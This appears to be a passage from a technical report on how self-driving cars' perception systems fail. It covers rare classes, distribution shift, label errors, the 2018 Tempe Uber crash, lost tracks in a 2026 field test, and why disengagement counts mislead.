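
StreamPETR, the detector that SemLT3D builds on, scored about 17 times higher on common classes than on rare ones. The basic version of SemLT3D nearly doubled the score for rare classes but lost 2.4 points on common ones. Yang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for the standard remedies of showing the model rare examples more often or giving them more weight in the loss. Both still depend on the same few examples. Knowledge from outside the driving data helped much more, although even FOMO-3D's score for rare classes was about a third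 of its score for common ones.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a large company. The nuScenes dataset contains less than six hours of driving, and a company's fleet can collect far more examples of every class.

To find a rare-class problem, an investigator should calculate recall for each class separately. Standard nuScenes scoring makes this harder because it merges children, police officers, construction workers and strollers into "pedestrian". A detector could miss most children and still get a good pedestrian score.

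The test set also has to contain enough examples. If it contains ten ladders and the model finds all ten, that sounds reassuring, but a model that misses 26% of ladders would still find all ten about once in 20 tries. With 100 ladders and no misses, the corresponding figure is 3%. In general, after n successes and no failures, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

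This assumes that the examples are independent, which a hundred frames of the same ladder would not be.

### Do detectors miss some people more than others?

Even a separate score for adults can conceal differences between them. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on street images labelled with each pedestrian's pose. They compared detection rates by leg position, elbow position, body orientation and which parts of the body were hidden. Detection rates fell more when the lower body was hidden than when the head or upper body was. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest pedestrians overall and had the smallest gaps between groups, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and fairness in this test.

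Parked cars hide the part of the body that mattered most in the study. The finding may also be relevant to wheelchair users, whose outline below the waist differs from a standing person's, but the study measured pose, not disability. Measuring the miss rate for wheelchair users would require a test set that labels enough of them.

The evidence on skin tone is harder to interpret. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2019 study that found significant differences in pedestrian detection by gender or race. The results on pose suggest that such gaps could have another cause. If people in one group more often stood behind cars or far from the camera, a simple comparison would show a gap even if skin tone had no effect.

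A better test would compare people at the same distance, in the same light and with the same amount of the body visible. It should also report the unadjusted gap, because that reflects the risk people face on the street. If a detector misses people with dark skin mainly at night, adjusting for lighting would explain the gap, but the detector would still miss them.

### Distribution shift

A model trained on many examples of an object can still fail when conditions change. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman illustrates this with training data that form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and the model may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, so the model has no basis for a response.

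Ordinary things can cause a shift too. Koopman's examples include heavy parkas in summer and, if the training drives avoided construction zones, high-visibility vests. A new city brings different signs, vehicles and clothing. A new camera may change the colour and sharpness of every image, even on a familiar street.

Vassilev and colleagues measured how weather, light and obstructions affect how well models detect a stop sign. They tested five detectors, two from the YOLO family and three from the DETR family, all trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. In a driving simulator, a car approached the sign at 30 miles per hour. The first round combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction, making 972 scenarios. A second round added 1,056 more, with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. They averaged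 the five models' scores and checked whether the average had reached 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

The average passed 0.75 well before that point in many scenarios, including clear weather with nothing in the way. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions. The table shows four of the failures the researchers picked out.

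| Conditions | Average score at stopping distance | Distance at which the score finally passed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, same ambulance | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Full cloud, extreme rain, fog and a low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | About 8 m |

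At 30 miles per hour, a car 11 metres from the sign will reach it in less than a second. In the night-time rain, the score also rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and then rose again as the car got closer. Software that started braking at the first peak might have stopped during the dip.

The ambulance was enough to cause a failure in perfect weather, so weather cannot be the main explanation in the first three rows. An obstruction also differs from distribution shift because it removes information from the image. Fog hides detail and also produces images unlike those in the training data. A better example of a shift is the drop in accuracy at night that Mahin and colleagues found in detectors trained on daytime images, although darkness also removes some detail.

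Vassilev and colleagues repeated the test on a real road, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 25 miles per hour, the average score was about 0 at the stopping distance of 19 metres and did not pass 0.75 until just before 13 metres. The five models agreed almost perfectly that there was no sign. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially when they were all trained on the same dataset.

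The study covers one kind of object, and its simulator simplifies weather and motion blur. A commercial system trained on years of driving in fog should do better than models trained on everyday photographs. The numbers are most useful for showing how quickly detection can become too late to help.

An investigator can look for a shift by grouping test results by weather, time of day, city and sensor version. If recall drops in one group, people should try to find the missed objects in the same images. If they can, the images contain enough information, and more training data from those conditions may help. Otherwise, the car needs a better sensor or a lower speed. To check a new camera, engineers can mount it on the same car as the old one, so that both record the same street at the same moment.

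### Objects that have no label

A detector with a fixed list of labels can't correctly name an object that is not on the list. Whoever designs the list will include cars and cyclists but may not think of mattresses or escaped horses.

Annotators draw no boxes around objects that are missing from their list of labels. If mattresses aren't on the list, the loss function treats them as background, and every mattress in the training data trains the model to report nothing. On the road, the car may give a mattress the wrong label or fail to report it. Failing to report it is usually more dangerous, because a planner will at least avoid an object with the wrong label.

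"Open-vocabulary" detectors search an image for objects that a user names, rather than for a fixed list of classes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) tested three of them alongside three conventional detectors. On Cityscapes, a public set of street images whose labels the researchers had checked and extended, the best open-vocabulary model had an average recall of 63%, compared with 50% to 52% for the conventional detectors. The test covered ordinary classes, so it does not show how well the open-vocabulary model would find an unusual object such as a mattress, and a user would still have to include "mattress" in the search.

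Kimbrell and colleagues use the behaviour of other traffic to detect obstacles that a car's perception system has missed. Their system checks whether at least two vehicles have made the same manoeuvre at nearly the same place within 20 seconds. If several cars change lanes far from a junction, the system applies a rule to infer that something is blocking the road there. The researchers say this corrected missed obstacles in simulation. It cannot help the first car to arrive, or a car on an empty road.

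To test for this cause, engineers can remove one class, such as strollers, from the training data and retrain the model. They then show it strollers and record whether it detects an object where each stroller is and what label it assigns. They can use the results to estimate how the model would respond to objects that nobody thought to list as a class, though a stroller may be easier to detect than a mattress because it resembles other things that people push.

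### Accidental cues

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the right label, including patterns unrelated to the object. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* reports an example from its 2025 experiments, in which a model labelled a land bird as a water bird because there was water behind it. The model had learned a pattern that holds in its training images but not everywhere.

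Koopman's team found a similar fault in an early driving system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, so it contained few people in yellow coats or vests. Koopman suggests that such a system may learn to label anything yellow as a road sign. If so, two causes worked together, because the gap in the data made colour a reliable cue during training.

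*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests this kind of error with artificial images of four types of vehicle (sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks) in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings, which gives 16 combinations. Such tests usually measure accuracy on the worst combination, because a model that relies on the setting can still do well on average. Most standard methods for preventing this reliance failed almost completely. The paper's own method, which swaps the backgrounds of training images so that they no longer predict the vehicle, did much better. The same researchers designed the test and the remedy, so the result is better evidence that the problem is hard than that the method solves it.

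It is less clear how common such cues are in working systems. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) examined a planner, not a detector, but its method is useful here. The method uses distances and movements to estimate which objects should matter to the car, then flags any others that influence the plan. In a controlled test where the researchers chose in advance which objects mattered, 95% of the flags were correct, compared with 34% for a method that measured only influence.

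On the nuScenes dataset, the planner mostly relied on relevant objects, with occasional severe exceptions. Suppressing the irrelevant objects did not change the planner's usual error score, which is based on the distance between its path and the recorded one. A company that relies on that score could miss the problem.

The most direct test is to change only the suspected cue. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) explains that if changing a feature that should not matter changes the label, the model was relying on that feature. An investigator who suspects that a detector relies on yellow clothing can recolour only the coat in the recorded image and run the detector again. The edit has to be realistic, or the model may respond to traces of the editing instead.

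Deliberately altered objects give more evidence of what models rely on. Vassilev and colleagues changed the contrast, texture and colour of a stop sign in bright, clear conditions. As the car approached, the average score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15. It was 0.40 at the stopping distance and did not settle at a high level until the car was about 8 metres away. Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which a small addition to a stop sign made a model label it a speed limit sign. These results suggest that the models depended heavily on surface appearance, while a human driver can also use the sign's shape and position. Dirt, fading and reflections also change a sign's surface, so this weakness matters even when nobody has tampered with the sign.

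### Wrong and missing labels

The loss function measures error against the annotators' labels, even when those labels are wrong. Suppose the annotators missed 40% of distant pedestrians at random (an invented figure). The model then minimises its loss by giving distant pedestrians a score of 0.6, the fraction that were labelled. If the car discards every detection that scores below 0.7, it will ignore all such pedestrians. More training data with the same fault would only bring the model's scores closer to 0.6.

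Penquitt and colleagues checked how often such errors occur by relabelling four public datasets, including two of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators first marked every object they could find, then drew boxes, and at least 11 people voted on the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348 in KITTI (60%) and from 62,649 to 65,856 in Cityscapes (5%).

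The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that the original annotators had marked as "don't care", and many of the added objects were small. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% agreement on the class, missing labels came to 2.4% of the original total, badly placed boxes to 5.5% and wrong classes to 1.2%. The researchers conclude that missing labels are the main source of error in all four datasets, but under this stricter count, badly placed boxes were more common in three of them.

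With the new labels, the average precision of YOLOv8-L, a conventional detector, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 on KITTI. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary model, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its "false" detections had been real objects without labels. The researchers say the ranking of models stayed largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first. The conventional models had apparently learned to leave out the same kinds of objects as KITTI's original labels, which raised their scores when they were tested against those labels.

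Small errors in position also matter. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimated typical errors from a limited number of recordings and added errors of that size to the test labels of Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. One detector's scores fell by more than the margin by which it had led the benchmark. A company that chooses between two detectors on a margin that small may be choosing the one that better fits the labelling errors.

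Automated labelling could introduce further mistakes if the people checking the labels trust them too readily. Penquitt and colleagues compared annotators who saw a suggested class with those who did not. Seeing the suggestion raised support for it by about 6 percentage points on Cityscapes but had no such effect on KITTI, so the bias seems to depend on how ambiguous the objects are.

Software can help find label errors, but not very reliably. The best method tested was also one of the simplest: a person reviews the detector's confident detections that match no label, starting with the highest scores. On Cityscapes, this found 44% of the label errors, and 28% of the flagged cases were real errors. More elaborate methods, which had done well on artificial errors, did worse on real ones. An investigator should therefore also have several people label a random sample of images without seeing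 the existing labels. This can reveal objects that both the annotators and the detector missed.

### Do rare cases ever run out?

More data can repair many of these faults, but critics doubt that it will ever repair them all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued this since at least 2016, when he said that driverless cars did well in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with things they had not seen before. A human driver who has never come across a parade can work out that it is best to stop and wait, but a system that depends on similar examples may not.

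Marcus repeated the argument in 2023 in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*. He conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem, but said new cases kept appearing, such as a driverless car that had just got stuck in concrete.

Koopman argues that rare events on the road have a "heavy tail", which means that each kind is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is substantial. He compares this to estimating lottery prizes from a sample of a million tickets. The sample will probably contain no grand prize, so it gives no information about the outcome that matters most.

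The number of kinds of rare hazard makes a large difference, as the invented example below shows. In both columns, a fleet has driven 200 million miles and met a rare hazard once every 100,000 miles.

| | Few kinds of hazard | Many kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that exist | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Rare hazards met so far | 2,000 | 2,000 |
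| Different kinds met so far | All 100 | About 1,980 |
| Chance that the next one is of a new kind | Almost 0 | About 98% |

If rare hazards recur often enough, collecting data will eventually solve the problem. If they seldom recur, a fleet could double its mileage and still find that almost every rare hazard is new. Koopman believes the second case is closer to reality. He also points out that new cases can consist entirely of familiar things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign may be about to cross the road, while a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole is telling the car to wait until the sign turns. A model may train on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning this difference.

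Companies can search their fleets' images for rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. If an object appears in 1 of 100,000 images, a search of a billion images can find up to 10,000 examples. Waymo's Critic, which searches recordings for poor driving, serves a similar purpose. Models may also need fewer examples than they used to. FOMO-3D, which uses knowledge from internet images, scored 27.6 on rare classes, more than twice BEVFusion's score, without scoring lower on common classes. This shows that such knowledge can partly replace missing driving data.

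A car can also avoid many objects without identifying them. Lidar can show that something solid is in the lane, and the car can brake for it whether it is a mattress or a horse. This works well for unfamiliar obstacles, but it has two limits. The laser points may not show whether an object is an empty cardboard box or a concrete block, so the car will sometimes brake unnecessarily. More importantly, the right response to some objects depends on what they are. A car that detected the Austin school bus only as a large obstacle could have broken the law by driving around it, even without hitting anything.

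Koopman also doubts that extra data will always fix a known problem. He cites a Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct, but this doesn't fit Waymo very well, because the company keeps explicit objects in its system and rejects pure end-to-end driving. The case is evidence that retraining can fail, but because school buses are common, it doesn't show that the supply of rare cases is endless.

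The critics have shown that new edge cases keep appearing, but in their essays they argue from examples and do not measure how fast the remaining risk is falling. Koopman also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. On that definition, edge cases would run out only if cars stopped making such mistakes, so the claim that edge cases will persist is almost impossible to disprove.

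Marcus's stronger claim, that it was "insane" to expand without a solution to edge cases, has held up less well. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, though with help from remote staff. That help supports Koopman's view that the software cannot yet handle every case alone.

The evidence for the reply is also incomplete. Benchmarks show that detectors are getting better at rare classes that researchers have already named, which is easier than coping with a hazard nobody has thought of. Fleet searches have a similar weakness, because they can miss an object that the car failed to detect and passed without incident.

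Koopman says the useful question is whether companies can catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. Companies could help answer it by publishing what share of their recent incidents were of a kind they had never seen before, and whether that share falls as their fleets drive more miles.

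## Kinds of recognition failure and the takeovers they cause

Gaps in the training data, difficult scenes and badly chosen thresholds all show up as errors in the list of objects that perception sends to the planner. An investigator usually starts from what the car did, such as braking on an empty road, and works back to the error. The table below lists the main kinds of error. "Log" means the recorded list of objects together with the raw sensor data from the same moments.

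| Failure | What the log shows | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No entry for an object that a person can find in the images or laser points | Drives on without braking |
| False detection | An entry with nothing at that place in the raw data, often for only a few frames | Brakes or swerves for nothing |
| Misclassification | An entry in the right place with the wrong label, or with a label that keeps changing | Follows the rules for a different object, such as passing a school bus as if it were a parked truck |
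| Wrong position or speed | A box that sits beside the laser points, or a speed that jumps between frames | Brakes for a car in the next lane, passes too close or stops too late |
| Lost or switched track | An object's history ends while the object is still there, or two objects swap histories | Moves into occupied space, or predicts one object's path from another's past |
| Late detection | A first entry at short range, although earlier frames already contain the object | Brakes hard at the last moment |
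| Misread state | The right object with the wrong state, such as "green" for a red light, or no entry for a hand signal | Runs the light, waits at a green one or ignores the person directing traffic |

Different recognition errors can produce the same behaviour. A car that brakes on a clear road may have detected an object that isn't there, placed a parked car half a metre too far into its lane or read a green light as red. Comparing the car's list of detected objects with the raw sensor data usually shows which error occurred. A missed detection takes more work to find because the object isn't on the list, so somebody has to search the images and laser points for it.

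*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, summarises a hazard analysis of a generic Level 4 taxi. The analysis considers sensors that fail to detect an object, detect it only intermittently or get stuck reporting the same object. A stuck report could look like a normal track in the log, except that the object's position or speed never changes.

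A driverless car can behave dangerously even when its perception system has correctly reported every object in view. If a bus hides an oncoming car, the perception system cannot detect that car until it comes into view, so the planner should allow for the possibility that one is there. An investigator who records this failure as a late detection will send it to the perception team instead of the planning team.

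### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, on a dry road with street lighting. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

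Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still a little over 100 metres away. The system then changed its label for her repeatedly but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the car's left |
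| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

The system's assumptions about how an object would move depended on its label. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The system had no default destination for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from the person's observed speed as long as the label stayed the same. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

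The system also normally used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go next, but it discarded them whenever the object's label changed. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved nearly 5 metres sideways in the first three and a half seconds after the radar detected her. A line through her positions during that time would have pointed into the car's lane, but the system kept discarding them as it relabelled her.

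The lost history only partly explains the wrong predictions. The "bicycle" label lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for most of that time the system had some history to use. It still predicted that the bicycle would ride along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the assumption attached to the label than to the sideways movement, so keeping the same wrong label might not have saved her.

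### How many seconds the car had

Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the Volvo could achieve on that road. It had also limited the system to increasing its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. These limits imply a stopping distance of about 42 metres from 44.6 miles per hour, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction between 5.6 and 2.1 seconds before impact, a window of about three and a half seconds, would therefore have allowed the system to stop the car within its normal limits.

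It used none of that time. The car slowed slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system detected an object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that the object would be fully in its way, so the steering plan no longer worked. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency because it needed harder or more sudden braking than the limits allowed.

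When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system then checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the crash. It could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, an instant before impact.

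After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared under that new limit, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at roughly 23 miles per hour. This simple calculation ignores any delay in the brakes. The one-second delay was meant to cope with a detector that produced too many false detections, but it also held back braking for a real person whom the car had detected.

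The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system active. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The exact result deserves some caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB still concluded that switching the system off had removed a layer of safety, and Uber later arranged for both systems to run together.

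Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This shows that the sensors had recorded enough information to recognise her. It is weaker evidence that the new software was generally safe, because Uber had changed it after studying this crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the one-second delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

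### Why the operator did not take over

The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last glance there began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the woman, and lasted about 5 seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car made no sound when the one-second delay began and sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

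The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that nearly always works.

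Putting the operator first in the explanation makes sense for a test car, because Uber knew its software would make mistakes and had hired a person to catch them. A driverless taxi has no such person, so if one made the same series of errors, the main explanation would have to be the software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path.

A search of the logs could easily miss this kind of failure. The system reported no sensor fault. It had detected the woman, so a search for missed detections would have found nothing. The only disengagement in the last 19 minutes came when the operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The best clue was one object whose label changed several times in four seconds.

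### Lost tracks in a 2026 field test

Uber's system discarded the woman's history but continued to detect her. A car can also lose an object altogether, which was the most common perception failure in one field test. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of a Volkswagen van running Autoware, a free driving system whose code anyone can inspect. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 trips along a suburban route of city streets, country roads and a stretch of highway. It drove itself for 236 kilometres, with a safety driver on board and a remote operator available.

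Humans took over 30 times, or about once every 8 kilometres. The researchers went through the recordings and assigned each takeover a main cause.

| Cause | Takeovers | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | 8 lost objects and 4 misread traffic lights |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | 6 cases of getting stuck behind vehicles parked in the lane, and 2 of failing to allow for hidden traffic |
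| Safety driver | 6 | 20% | The van was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | 10% | The computer lost its connection to the vehicle's controls |
| Localisation | 1 | 3.3% | The van's estimate of its own position drifted by about 2 metres |

In the eight lost-object cases, an object the van had been tracking dropped off the list while it was still there. In one case, the object was a bus directly ahead. The planner then treated the road as clear and commanded the van to accelerate into the space the bus occupied.

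A track depends on regular detections. In each frame, the tracker predicts where every known object should be and looks for a detection nearby. If it finds one, it updates the object's position and speed. If not, it can keep the object on the list for a while using the prediction alone. After enough misses, it deletes the object, and the planner then treats the space as empty.

Suppose the van is stopped 8 metres behind a bus when the track disappears, and it accelerates forward at 1.5 metres per second squared (both figures are invented). It will reach the bus in about 3.3 seconds. In the first second it moves only 75 centimetres, which could easily look like a normal start in slow traffic. The safety driver then has little more than two seconds to realise that something is wrong and brake.

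Keeping lost objects on the list for longer would prevent some of these failures, but it would also keep some objects on the list after they had gone. If the bus turns into a side street and the detector loses it during the turn, the van may wait behind a bus that is no longer there. A better rule would consider what the object can physically do. A bus standing a few metres ahead cannot vanish between two frames, so a tracker should require strong evidence before it deletes the track, such as laser points from the road surface where the bus had been. Motro and Ghosh's work on persistent misses suggests that three missed frames in a row are poor evidence that an object has left.

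Seegert and colleagues do not establish why the detector stopped finding these objects. The van's object detector used only lidar, so the cameras presumably could not keep the bus on the list when the detector lost it. A system that combines several sensors might lose fewer tracks.

### Four traffic lights out of 316

The four traffic-light errors show that failures can be frequent even when the success rate is high. Three times, the van's software read a red light as green or as switched off, and once it failed to detect a green light and the van stayed where it was. The van passed 312 of the 316 lights without a takeover, a success rate of 98.7%. Seegert and colleagues estimate that the error rate for single frames was probably below 1%, because a few wrong frames in a row were enough to cause a takeover.

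The full route had 13 traffic lights. If errors at different lights are independent, the chance of getting through all 13 is 0.987¹³, or about 85%. So roughly one trip in seven would include a traffic-light error, even though the software handles almost 99% of lights correctly. For a taxi making 20 such trips a day, that is about three errors a day.

These results come from one van, one route and a research system, and commercial software performs far better. The sample is also small: with 12 perception failures among 30 takeovers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, even if every takeover was independent of the others. The researchers also left out two trips because they knew the lidar detection was not working. That is reasonable for a study of how the software normally behaves, but the figures therefore do not include every perception failure during those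 four days.

Perception's share also depends on whether the six unnecessary takeovers are counted. Without them, perception accounts for 12 of the remaining 24, or half. Five of the six unnecessary takeovers happened as the van approached an object that it had detected. The drivers could not tell that it had detected the object and were probably worried that the van would not stop. Their caution was understandable, since the van did sometimes lose objects.

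### When a takeover begins

A log usually records a takeover as the moment when the system switches off, but the driver may have reacted earlier. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday traffic. The cars had Level 2 driver-assistance systems and were not driverless. Each recording combines video with vehicle data from 10 seconds before the system switched off to 10 seconds after.

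Many takeovers did not involve a failure. The driver wanted to turn or change lanes, or had to brake for a red light, which the system was not designed to handle. The researchers removed these cases and any with an unclear context, which left 6,206 of the 16,446 takeovers (38%).

In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system switched off. An investigator who looks only at the frame marked "disengaged" may therefore be looking too late. The error that alarmed the driver must have come before the driver first moved the pedal or wheel, and people need time to react, so the search should begin several seconds earlier.

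The danger continues after the human takes control. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

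This doesn't show that taking over made things worse, because the gap was already closing and a driver needs time to build up braking. But it does mean that a takeover can come too late even when the driver is attentive. It also means that a company should not treat everything after the switch as the driver's responsibility, since the software may have created the situation the driver took over.

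The researchers also looked for what prompted drivers to take over. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven during the approach. The model responds to "looming", the closing speed relative to the remaining distance, which corresponds to how quickly the vehicle ahead seems to grow. A takeover was more likely when looming was greater in the assisted car than in the simulation. This could happen because the system detected the vehicle late, or because it detected the vehicle in time but braked later than people like. The recordings do not include which target the factory-fitted systems had selected, so they cannot show which explanation applies to those cars.

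### Why disengagement counts mislead

For about a decade, most public knowledge of these failures came from the disengagement reports that companies testing in California had to file. Researchers used the reports to identify the most common causes. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning. Khan and colleagues studied the reports for 2022 and 2023 and attributed 17% of disengagements with a known cause to perception, 24% to predicting what other road users would do and 21% to planning.

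Much of the gap between the two results may come from the categories they used. Machine learning can be involved in perception, prediction and planning, and the shares that Khan and colleagues found for these three add up to 62%. A figure for "machine learning" therefore cannot be read as the share of objects that cars failed to recognise. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences, since the studies covered different companies and software.

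The reports were often too vague to support a firm diagnosis. In 2022 and 2023, only 4% of reports had a distinct description, so most companies were apparently reusing stock phrases. Khan and colleagues had to infer causes from this wording, and they say their categories mostly describe what the system could not do rather than the root cause. For example, "inaccurate object detection" could cover most of the rows in the table at the start of this section.

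An earlier study that they review had even less usable data. It began with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, but two companies had filed about 147,000 of them and had described every human-initiated one as "operator takeover". The researchers dropped those records, which would have made the totals mostly reflect how two companies filled in their reports. After further exclusions, 5,731 disengagements remained.

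The counts also depend on when drivers choose to take over. Drivers started 86% of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023, some of them purely as a precaution. Suppose two companies use identical software and each drive 10,000 miles on similar roads. Company A tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt, while company B tells them to wait and see whether the car recovers. Company A would probably record more disengagements.

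| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition failures | 10 | 10 |
| Failures in which the driver took over | 10 | 4 |
| Takeovers when nothing was wrong | 30 | 1 |
| Disengagements reported | 40 | 5 |

Company A reports eight times as many disengagements, although its cars are no worse and its testing is probably safer. A company can lower its number by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, or by choosing easier roads. Inattentive drivers, such as Uber's operator in Tempe, can also lower the number, because they don't take over when they don't notice a failure.

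According to Seegert and colleagues, studies of the California reports have found rates from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold range. Some of that variation must reflect real differences in the software, but there is no way to tell how much from the reports.

Takeovers are still useful if someone examines them one at a time. Seegert and colleagues sorted theirs by what would probably have happened without the driver: an accident, a brief error from which the van would have recovered, a traffic violation, a van stuck in the road or nothing at all. This requires sensor recordings and a judgement about events that never took place, and the researchers admit that their severity ratings are subjective. But it separates takeovers in which the van lost track of a bus from those in which the driver was just nervous, which a total cannot do. Within one company, a rise in lost tracks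 on the same roads with the same drivers would also be a meaningful warning.

### What California collects now

In 2026, California replaced its disengagement counts with narrower reports. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure that affects the driving "on a sustained basis". The California DMV says stakeholders had asked for a measure that excluded routine events unrelated to safety.

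That wording doesn't make clear whether brief recognition errors count. If a car loses a bus for two seconds and then finds it again, one company could report a failure and another nothing. The new numbers may therefore depend on how each company interprets the rule, as the old ones depended on each driver's caution. The measure also covers only takeovers by test drivers, so it provides little information about cars without test drivers.

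Hard-braking reports could reveal more about recognition. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies testing these cars to report when the system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. For each event, the company must give the type of object that triggered the braking, with "no recognized object" as one option, as well as the object's distance and how fast the car was approaching it. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect. Companies must also report their mileage every month, so hard-braking rates can be calculated.

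"No recognized object" is not a count of cars braking for nothing. When a detector registers a pedestrian who isn't there, the system records a recognised object, and the report will presumably list a vulnerable road user. Only the raw sensor data can show that the street was empty. The speed limit also excludes many city streets, where driverless taxis do much of their driving.

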